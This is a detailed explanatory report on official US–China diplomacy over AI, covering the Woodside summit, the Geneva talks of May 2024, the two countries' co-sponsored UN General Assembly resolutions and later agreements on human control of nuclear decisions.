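# US–China official AI talks and the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear decisions

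## How the two governments came to discuss AI, and what their statements can commit them to

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each government treats the other as its main rival. Since November 2023 they have also taken a few official steps on AI together. In May 2024 officials met in Geneva for the two governments' first talks on AI risk, but no second round followed. At the United Nations that year, each country backed the other's resolution on AI, and in November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump opened a new dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

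None of this limits what either country may build. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on slowing AI development, discusses a scenario that goes much further than a channel for incident reports. In it, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), then pause work on the most capable models from 2035 to 2040. The small steps so far could mean that two rivals can strike bargains wherever their interests overlap, and that bigger bargains will follow as the overlap grows. They could equally mean that the two will agree only to what requires them to give up nothing. Deciding between these readings requires a careful look at what each side wanted and exactly what it promised.

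### Why talk to a rival, and why distrust the talks

A government can want its rival's AI systems to stay under control without trusting the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state gains when a competitor loses control of a superintelligent system, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Not all Chinese experts found this pressing at first. In January 2024, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote that talk of AI wiping out humanity had a tinge of science fiction, though they still thought both governments owed the public a response. (The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, translated their article as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*.) By May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International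 Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, was warning that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China.

Misuse by third parties draws the widest agreement. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, doubts nearly everything else about the talks. But in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that a terrorist group with an AI-designed biological weapon could be a catastrophe for both countries, and that dealing with such risks will eventually take cooperation. Semafor reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly described the aim of the planned 2026 talks as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

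Another danger is an unintended crisis. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warned in May 2026 that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. Diplomats have long used confidence-building measures, modest steps such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. A senior Biden official had the Cold War precedent in mind before the Geneva talks, telling reporters that the United States had "a long history of engaging with competitors on issues of global safety and security", as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

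Both sides are quite suspicious of the talks, but in different ways. Americans mostly fear giving away a lead. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that US policymakers saw AI as "a winner-takes-all race" and that almost none of them supported formal talks on governing it with China. The article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, appeared days before Trump and Xi agreed to hold such talks, so Mehta's account of the mood may have quickly become outdated. The worry behind it remains. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. McGuire expects Beijing to use them to gain access to American technology, and thinks it would probably break any agreement that constrained it.

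Chinese officials suspect the reverse, that the leading country wants to stop the race while it is ahead. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, told the Los Angeles Times that they "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". McGuire traces this attitude to Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks helped cause the Soviet Union's collapse.

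US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, sustain this suspicion. Chinese AI companies and officials call them the biggest constraint on their progress. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters in November 2023 that American curbs of this kind were "creating risks instead of 'de-risking'", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023). Washington has at times loosened the rules and at times tightened them. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a gap that let users reach restricted American chips remotely through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American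 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Five days later Bessent, back from a Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Most American writers on the subject want to keep export controls separate from AI talks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. McGuire agrees, as do MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, though they are much friendlier to talks than McGuire. Wang and Zhu, by contrast, want the dialogue to cover the misuse of export controls. So the two sides disagree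 about what belongs on the agenda.

### Bletchley and Woodside

The United States and China first endorsed a shared description of AI's dangers at an AI safety summit in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023. They were among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, joined in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). These governments recognized a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, through deliberate misuse or failures of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their commitments were slight, since they resolved only to cooperate, support research and act "as appropriate". The declaration set no limits on anyone and gave no date except a hope of meeting again in 2024.

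Two weeks later, on 15 November, Biden and Xi met for four hours at an estate in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House later described this as a decision to convene government experts to discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. Wang Yi counted more than 20 results from the summit. *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), the summary published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives AI only one sentence, after climate change.

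The agreement promised Track I dialogue, meaning official talks between government representatives. Track II dialogue is unofficial, and the experts who take part, some with close ties to their governments, cannot commit a state to anything. Track II has been more active. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former US diplomat Kimmel, cites a count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization. Kimmel also asked two small groups to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. The seven former US officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The six people from Track II and AI safety work were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample was small and drawn mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap is a reason to be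 careful about treating progress in Track II as a forecast of what governments will do.

### Reading two readouts

The Woodside meeting produced no joint text on AI. Each government published a readout, its own summary of the meeting, and the two differ. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023).

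| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks | Government talks to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve AI safety | Stronger cooperation "in various areas including China-U.S. government talks on AI" |
| Setting | A sentence of its own, after the military channels | A shared sentence with counternarcotics; elsewhere, a field of common interest like climate change |
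| Technology controls | Biden: the US will keep its advanced technology from undermining its own security | Xi: US export controls "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" |

The two governments' accounts overlap only in saying that there would be talks on AI, so that is all both have publicly acknowledged. The words "risk" and "safety" appear only in the American account, so at this point they describe what Washington wanted to discuss. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) noted at the time, in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, that the Chinese version was vaguer. Neither government reported the other leader's position on technology controls, which is also informative. A reader comparing the two accounts in November 2023 could have guessed that the delegations would arrive in Geneva expecting different conversations, which, by Singer's account, they did.

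The two governments sometimes use nearly identical sentences, as they did in September 2026 to announce the new dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions together. The main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's official name for AI since that month, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Matching sentences suggest that negotiators agreed on the wording beforehand, and make it harder for either side to claim later that it meant something else.

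### From readout to treaty

US law distinguishes treaties and executive agreements, which are legally binding, from nonlegal agreements that contain "political commitments" (Congressional Research Service, 2015). A political commitment is a public promise by a government or leader that has no legal force. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the distinction depends on what the parties intend. A document that they mean to carry "political or moral weight", but not to bind them legally, is not an international agreement. The standard example of such a document is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political settlement between the Cold War blocs that President Gerald Ford signed along with other national leaders.

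Nothing the United States and China have done together on AI is legally binding, so it is more useful to compare how strongly different forms of nonbinding statement commit them. Parallel readouts are the weakest, because there is no common text and each government can describe the meeting as it likes. A joint statement is stronger, because both sides must approve the same words. The two governments issued one on climate change, the Sunnylands Statement, around the time of the Woodside meeting, but they did not issue one on AI. A UN General Assembly resolution brings in other states as witnesses, but it is not binding, and its wording tends to stay general because it has to suit nearly every country.

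A political commitment with a mechanism ranks higher. It combines a promise with something meant to keep working after the leaders go home, such as a schedule of meetings or a hotline. The incident channel of September 2026, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported, belongs in this category, at least on paper. A treaty with verification ranks highest. Verification is any means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, from satellite photographs to on-site inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union reached such agreements on strategic weapons while remaining enemies, but *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that they are rare.

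The order is rough, and a higher rung is not always the better choice. A hotline that people answer may well be more useful than a treaty full of loopholes. In the AI section of *Three Takeaways*, Matt Sheehan advised Washington against making binding agreements its main aim. Sheehan argued that each country's own regulations would do more to make AI safe than any bilateral text, so the two countries should first learn how each other's rules work. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander similarly called for a modest exchange of technical practice that would require no negotiation.

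### Five questions for each case

An agreement's form determines only part of its value. Five questions help assess the rest, and the history of US–China diplomacy gives a reason to ask each one.

1. How specific is the promise? Kimmel points out that Xi's call in July 2026 for "secure and controllable" AI could refer to protecting users, or to protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. Two governments can agree on a phrase like that and agree on nothing else.

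2. What does keeping it cost? A government that gives up something it never wanted has shown little about its willingness to give up something it does want. McGuire's case against optimism rests largely on this point: serious safety commitments would slow China's effort to catch up, and the promises so far have not.

3. Can anyone check it? In 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. The price of checking matters as well. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving the cost of monitoring lets a pause between two AI powers hold through month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

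4. Was there follow-through? During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, the US defense secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line that the two militaries had set up for crises. The Chinese side did not connect the call.

5. Did it survive a change of government? A new president inherits no legal duty from a predecessor's political commitment. Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue and found little interest. (Treaties are sturdier but not permanent: the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.) Dialogues can also break down with the same leaders in office, as several did when China suspended them over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

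The promise to talk made at Woodside was vague about the subject and required very little of either government, but anyone could check whether officials met. They met once, six months later. No second round followed under Biden, and the Trump administration showed little interest in one until 2026.

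## The Geneva talks of May 2024

The only official US–China meeting on AI under Biden took place on 14 May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours at a Geneva hotel.

The meeting took six months to arrange. Sullivan and Wang Yi worked on it in Bangkok in January, according to a senior US official in the White House's *Background Press Call on Administration Travel to China* (2024). In the days before the talks, Washington publicly set very low expectations. An official told reporters that the talks were about "risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems, and would not aim at "any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024) added that Washington expected no joint statement, and that the delegations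 would discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety".

Washington also ruled some subjects out. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," an official said in a Reuters report that CNBC Africa published as *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The official ruled out joint research too. Washington still planned to complain that China's rapid use of AI, including by its military, often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. A Chinese official reading this in advance could have found the invitation rather one-sided, since the Americans wanted to discuss their own worries but would not negotiate over their technology protection policies, which were China's main grievance.

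### Who was in the room

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American side. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council staff, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side.

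Six Chinese bodies took part, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Two handle foreign policy: the Foreign Ministry and the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Wang Yi directs. The other four were the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

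Washington put technology officials in charge, while Beijing chose the diplomat responsible for relations with the United States. In *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, published by Project Syndicate, Karman Lucero argues that China's leaders saw the talks as being about US–China relations first and AI governance second, and considered the subject too important to leave to technical experts or company bosses. The Americans wanted to discuss specific threats separately from the rest of the relationship. Lucero connects this to the US government's powers at home, where it has little ability to regulate private AI but broad authority over military uses.

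McGuire describes the contrast more harshly, saying that the United States sent leading technical experts, who outlined the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats, who complained about chip controls. That description fits the delegations' leaders better than the full Chinese list, which included the Cyberspace Administration, the agency that had issued what Lucero calls China's only hard national regulations on AI. But those rules mostly concern content, such as keeping chatbots in line with Party positions, so an official who enforced them might not have had much to say about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

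The American half of the contrast is also open to dispute. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, an analysis written ahead of the 2026 talks, describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking in Geneva" and the people running the channel as generalists. The two governments named only Chhabra, Center and Yang in their readouts, so the public record does not show how many of the other Americans knew how to test an AI model. McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was better placed to know, but had served in the administration and was defending its preparations.

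Asia Society points out that neither government put arms controllers in charge, although the State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry each have an arms control department. Nor did either government list its defense ministry among the participants. These choices make it unlikely that either expected to negotiate limits on weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither government mentioned such uses in its readout. The subject did come up in some form, since The Japan Times reported that officials from both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

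The Commerce Department's presence suited both agendas. The department housed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. It also wrote the export rules for chips, so Chinese officials could complain about those rules to it directly.

### What each government reported

The White House published its readout on 15 May. Yang's department posted China's on WeChat. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese readout and commented that the talks had produced very limited consensus and no agreement. The Chinese government's website carried an official English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

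| | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Topics | Approaches to AI safety and risk management | Risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe and fair" |
| International rules | Continue building global consensus around safe AI | The United Nations as "the main channel" |
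| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression on China in the field of AI" |
| What comes next | Open lines of communication on AI risk and safety | Carrying out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The White House reported its accusation that China had misused AI, and the Foreign Ministry reported its complaint about export controls, but neither mentioned the other's complaint. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that Watson, the White House spokesperson, did not elaborate on the type of misuse or on who else was behind it.

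English translations of China's protest differ in tone. The version on the Chinese government's website uses "solemn position" and US "repression", while Geopolitechs uses "stern stance" and US "pressure". Both translate the same Chinese sentence, so the difference is not evidence of how angry anyone was in Geneva.

The two governments also disagreed about which international bodies should set rules for AI. Beijing wanted a larger role for the UN, partly to keep American companies and the US government from having a decisive influence, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). US officials cooperated in UN bodies but focused mainly on the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China.

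Only the Chinese readout attributed a substantive view to both sides, namely that AI brings opportunities as well as risks. This was weaker than the Bletchley Declaration of six months earlier, in which the two governments had recognized a potential for catastrophic harm. The readouts therefore show no new agreement about the dangers of AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the talks the "first meeting" of a dialogue, which implies that it expected more, but neither government gave a date for another.

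### What participants said later

The fullest account of the meeting comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, published two years later. Four attendees told the newspaper that the US delegation arrived with high hopes, which were "abruptly dashed". They said the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

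These memories of high hopes do not quite match the advance briefings, in which officials told reporters to expect only an exchange of views. The delegation may have privately hoped for more than Washington was willing to promise. But the four spoke anonymously in May 2026, while Americans were arguing over whether to try such talks again, and a story about Chinese stonewalling was useful to one side of that argument.

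*MAD problem*, another article from that month, cites people familiar with the talks for a stronger version, in which the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted its chip controls. This is hard to reconcile with China's readout, according to which both sides presented their views on the risks of AI and their measures for governing it. The four attendees' version is easier to believe, because officials can describe their own regulations, dismiss the other side's worst fears and still spend much of the day on chips.

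Americans who worked on the talks disagree about why the Chinese side behaved this way. Sullivan thinks its lack of interest was mostly sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that China's leaders were "not as AGI-pilled as the United States", meaning they were less convinced that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a human can) was coming and would change everything. They were more interested in spreading AI through the economy, and they found warnings about loss of control "a bit abstract". Sullivan believes Xi and Wang Yi accepted in principle that the two countries had to cooperate, but felt much less urgency than Washington and expected the process to take a long time.

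Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is really uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He thinks China fell behind because it could not keep up, not because it chose a different goal. As evidence, he cites leaders of top Chinese AI labs who complain about their shortage of computing power and, in some cases, say they may never catch up with their American competitors.

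If Sullivan is right, better evidence of danger could change Beijing's position in another round of talks, and he says that Chinese urgency has since grown. If the indifference was a bargaining posture, as Remler's account suggests, Chinese officials may keep returning to chips however good the evidence becomes. Both explanations could be partly right, since an official who considers a risk remote loses little by talking about something else.

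Chinese accounts of the talks are scarce, and none is nearly as detailed as the American ones. Yang's known public comments concern the next round of talks, not the first. In *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI* (Peng, 2024), Peng Nian, an outside analyst who directs a center for Asian studies in China, called the talks "a good beginning" and took them as a sign of common interests. The best evidence of how the Chinese side may have seen the meeting is secondhand. Lucero reports in Project Syndicate that many Chinese experts on AI governance saw the American strategy as disingenuous, or as a gambit to lock China into second place. Treating the American accounts as the whole story would be a mistake, particularly because McGuire, Sullivan and Remler had all served in the administration that arranged the talks.

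### Chips for safety

According to Singer, the United States had already rejected "chips for safety", a trade of looser export controls for Chinese safety commitments, in 2024. It is less clear that China ever proposed such a trade. China-US Focus reports that the Chinese representatives in Geneva tried to reverse the tightening of American limits on technology transfers and suggested joint AI research and development projects. Washington had ruled out both ideas before the meeting. Neither Singer nor China-US Focus describes any safety measure that China offered. If it offered none, its position was closer to a grievance, or perhaps a precondition, than to an offer to trade. The phrase is still useful for describing Washington's fear that safety talks would become a way to reopen the chip rules.

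Beijing had its own reasons for refusing to separate AI risks from export controls. The experts whom Lucero describes saw the dangers of AI as distant, while the export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. The controls also looked likely to expand. A week after the talks, Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore noted that Washington was considering restricting exports of advanced AI models, and that there were proposals to limit Chinese access to cloud computing, on top of the existing chip rules. In his commentary, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), Harjani expected the controls to remain an issue in any future round.

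The Americans objected that chips would give China a lasting gain in computing power, while China could later break a promise about safety. McGuire thinks nobody could verify such a promise. It would also have been awkward to sell more computing power to a government whose use of AI Washington had just criticized.

The argument continued when Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, three months after Geneva, and neither government had visibly changed its position. Sullivan defended the policy there as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, and described a "vigorous give-and-take" in which the two sides did not agree on some points. Chinese officials took the same position in the meetings as in public, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024).

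### The second round

Both governments said they wanted to meet again. In early June Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said Washington was interested in continuing. The two sides could, for example, compare how they were aligning their most advanced AI systems with human values, China-US Focus reported.

The clearest evidence of a plan for a second round comes from Sullivan's trip. On 28 August the two sides agreed to hold another round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) lists AI only among the subjects on which the two men discussed "progress and next steps". Sullivan went a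 little further at a press conference the next day, mentioning "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks". That evening Yang, who had led the Chinese side in Geneva, told reporters that the second round would take place "in due course", according to CGTN (2024).

In a reversal of the usual pattern, the Chinese government reported an agreement to meet, while the US government reported only progress towards one. Beijing may have been content to promise a meeting as long as nobody fixed the date. The same Chinese readout announced a video call between military commanders. The White House said the call would take place in "the near future" but gave no time for the AI talks.

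Biden left office in January 2025 without a second round of talks, and neither government has publicly explained why. The easiest explanation is the US election, since Beijing had little reason to hurry into talks with an administration that might soon leave office. Four days before the trip, a senior US official said on the White House press call that the next administration would decide how to use its channels with China. Harjani had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

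The calendar cannot fully explain why there was no second meeting of experts, though. Eight months passed between Geneva and the end of Biden's term, and Biden and Xi held a summit in that time and made their statement on nuclear weapons there. If both governments had badly wanted a second expert meeting, they could probably have held one. The low urgency that Sullivan describes on the Chinese side would help explain why they did not, as would the argument over chips, which gave each government reason to expect the same conversation again.

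Asia Society offers a third explanation, that the channel was not based in any institution. In both capitals, authority lay mostly with people who could not test AI models. Support from the two leaders therefore produced "a channel, not a process". Asia Society argues that this is why the channel did not survive the change of president. It may also explain the months before that, when no institution on either side was responsible for making sure the experts met again.

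### A failure or a first contact

Singer concludes that the Geneva talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress", and McGuire judges them more harshly. Both are right that the talks produced nothing either government could use. That standard is severe, because the American organizers had announced that they wanted no deliverables, but the talks also did badly by gentler standards. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, as saying at the time that the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued. They resumed only two years later, under another president.

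The more favorable view is that a first meeting was necessary and that it prepared the way for the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that November. Harjani called the talks an important precedent and suggested human control over nuclear weapons as a priority for the next ones. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, Remler and Jacob Stokes write that the statement came "after a year of grinding diplomacy". The Geneva talks, which Remler attended, fell in the middle of that year, so the timing fits this view.

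But "a year of grinding diplomacy" covers much more than one day in Geneva. Sullivan and Wang Yi spent many hours talking through their own channel, which had far more authority than the Geneva delegations. Sullivan's phrase "a breaking of the seal" refers to the nuclear statement itself, though it could easily be mistaken for praise of a first meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of that announcement rather than the policy, which each already favored for its own reasons. If so, they had little need of a technical dialogue to reach the agreement.

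The talks may still have helped by showing which subjects were workable. Discussions of runaway AI soon turned into arguments about chips, but the two delegations could apparently agree that a computer should not start a nuclear war, and doing so did not require either government to change its position on export controls.

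## The UN resolutions both states supported

The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, and a Chinese one in July, seven weeks after them. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, which means it formally backed the draft before the Assembly adopted it. The White House mentioned this in its readout of the Biden–Xi summit in Lima that November.

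The United States and China could not agree in Geneva on the purpose of AI talks, but both had put their names to two long UN resolutions about safe AI, development and human rights. Whether this apparent convergence was real depends on what the resolutions contain and on what the two governments did when the UN began to create AI institutions.

### The American resolution

A General Assembly resolution has a preamble, which gives background and reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly asks for something or decides it. The American resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is number 78/265 and has 13 operative paragraphs. In paragraph 1 the Assembly resolves to bridge the "digital divides" between and within countries. It turns to safe AI in paragraph 2, mainly as a way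 to reach the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, which cover poverty, health and similar matters.

Most of the safety content is in paragraph 6, which lists 17 measures that the Assembly encourages. They include testing AI systems and reducing their risks before deployment, letting users and outsiders report incidents, investing in security, and labeling or watermarking AI-generated content. But the Assembly qualifies the list at the start of the paragraph. States should take these measures "where appropriate", in line with national priorities, and while following their own "distinct" approaches to regulation, so a government could change nothing and still claim to be complying.

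The Assembly uses firmer language in paragraph 5, where it calls on all states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. In paragraph 4, it asks for help for developing countries, including technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase that lets the owner of the technology refuse.

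The draft of 11 March listed 55 sponsors, including the United States but not China. More than 120 other states had backed it by the day of adoption, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The Assembly adopted it on 21 March 2024 without a vote, meaning that no state asked for a recorded one. The American representative introduced the text by saying the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

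### The Chinese resolution

China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (78/311, 2024), is about helping poorer countries build and use AI. Most of its 15 operative paragraphs concern money, training and access. In paragraph 5, the UN General Assembly encourages richer states to offer technical assistance, courses, joint research laboratories and technology transfer, "on mutually agreed terms". In paragraph 7, it asks states to weigh the risks as well as the benefits of open-source AI, a field that Chinese companies later led. In paragraph 15, it asks the Secretary-General for a report on the difficulties that developing countries face.

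The Assembly also adopted this text without a vote, on 1 July 2024, according to its voting record. The text had more co-sponsors than the American one. Wang Yi put the number at 143 in a speech translated by Geopolitechs, which is consistent with the "over 140" in China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024).

China's resolution reaffirms the American one by name and repeats most of its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, including the demand for "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". It omits three items from the end of that definition (privacy preserving, oriented to sustainable development, and responsible) and adds the principle of "artificial intelligence for good for all".

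In the preamble, the Assembly also notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development. It gives no example, so a Chinese diplomat could take this to mean American export controls, and an American diplomat could reply that those controls are legal.

In Geneva, China had called the UN "the main channel" for international rules on AI. In paragraph 12 of the July resolution, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN, but only in international development cooperation, a narrower role than China may have wanted.

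### The wording side by side

| | 78/265, led by the United States | 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A list of measures, including testing before deployment and incident reporting | The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", with no list of safety measures |
| Development | The stated purpose of safe AI; help for poorer countries | The main subject, with detailed requests for training, finance and joint research |
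| Human rights | States should "refrain from or cease" using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Human rights "must be respected", but no request to stop using anything |
| Non-discriminatory access | Recognizes a need for more collaboration to promote a "non-discriminatory business environment" | "Calls upon the international community" to provide and promote one |

The wording on non-discriminatory access was already in the American resolution, in a long paragraph about competition and the private sector. China's drafters gave it a paragraph of its own and a stronger verb. It could serve as an argument against restrictions on selling chips to China, but neither resolution mentions chips, export controls or national security, and neither explains how to tell whether a business environment is discriminatory.

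Both resolutions leave out military AI. The American text defines the systems it covers as those "in the non-military domain". The Chinese text "does not touch" military development or use, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) also pointed out. The Assembly deals with military AI, and with AI in nuclear command, in separate resolutions. The exclusion made wide support much easier. It also means that the two states' joint support for these texts is no evidence of their positions on human control of nuclear decisions, the subject of Biden and Xi's best-known AI agreement later that year.

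The texts also contain nothing about loss of control, catastrophic harm or limits on the most capable models. The American resolution comes closest, with a brief reference to accidents and "threats from malicious actors" at the end of a sentence mostly about inequality and human rights. Both governments had gone further at Bletchley the previous November, in a text for only 28 countries.

### Why neither resolution binds, and what backing the other's text cost

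Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can discuss almost any international question, but it can normally only make recommendations to states. Members have agreed to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, not those recommendations. The main exceptions concern the UN itself, where the Assembly can set the budget, create bodies and choose their members. "Encourages" and "calls upon", which appear throughout both 2024 resolutions, do not oblige governments to act, whereas "establishes" creates a body. The only instruction with a deadline in either resolution is a request for the Secretary-General to report.

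(Assembly resolutions can sometimes serve as evidence of customary international law, which does bind states. That generally requires states to behave consistently and to believe the law obliges them to. Texts this full of "where appropriate" are a poor start.)

China gave up little by backing the American text. The text opened with digital divides, a Chinese priority, and its safety measures deferred to national approaches. China also gained some standing as a responsible AI power a few weeks before the Geneva talks. Its concession was mainly rhetorical, since critics of Chinese surveillance could now quote paragraph 5 against Beijing and point out that Beijing had sponsored it.

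The United States made a similar trade in July. It got a Chinese-led text that repeated American language on human rights and trustworthy AI and mentioned intellectual property in the preamble. It also avoided the awkwardness of appearing to oppose AI for poor countries when some 140 states supported the text. In return, it endorsed a sentence about non-discrimination that Chinese officials could quote against US export controls. It did not change those controls, and Sullivan was still defending them in Beijing that August.

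By co-sponsoring each other's resolutions, the two governments gave each other a statement to cite, but neither changed its policy. The support still had some value, since either could have let the other's resolution pass without adding its name. It showed that both wanted other countries to see them as cooperative on AI, but not that either would make concessions in order to cooperate.

### A panel, a Dialogue and an American change of mind

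In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging statement on international cooperation, with an annex on technology called the Global Digital Compact. In the Compact, member states decided to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on governing it. The details are in resolution 79/325, the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

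The Assembly used the verb "establishes" in this resolution, so it had an immediate but carefully limited effect. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation. They write one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of at most two days for governments, companies and others. It ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement. Neither may deal with military matters.

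Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries with which China often aligns itself, praised the outcome. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports no American statement on the AI text. The Trump administration had opposed international AI governance bodies in its AI Action Plan the month before. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a resolution about the UN's cooperation with a group of post-Soviet states, then cast the only vote against it. It could have done the same with the AI panel but did not, for reasons that are unclear.

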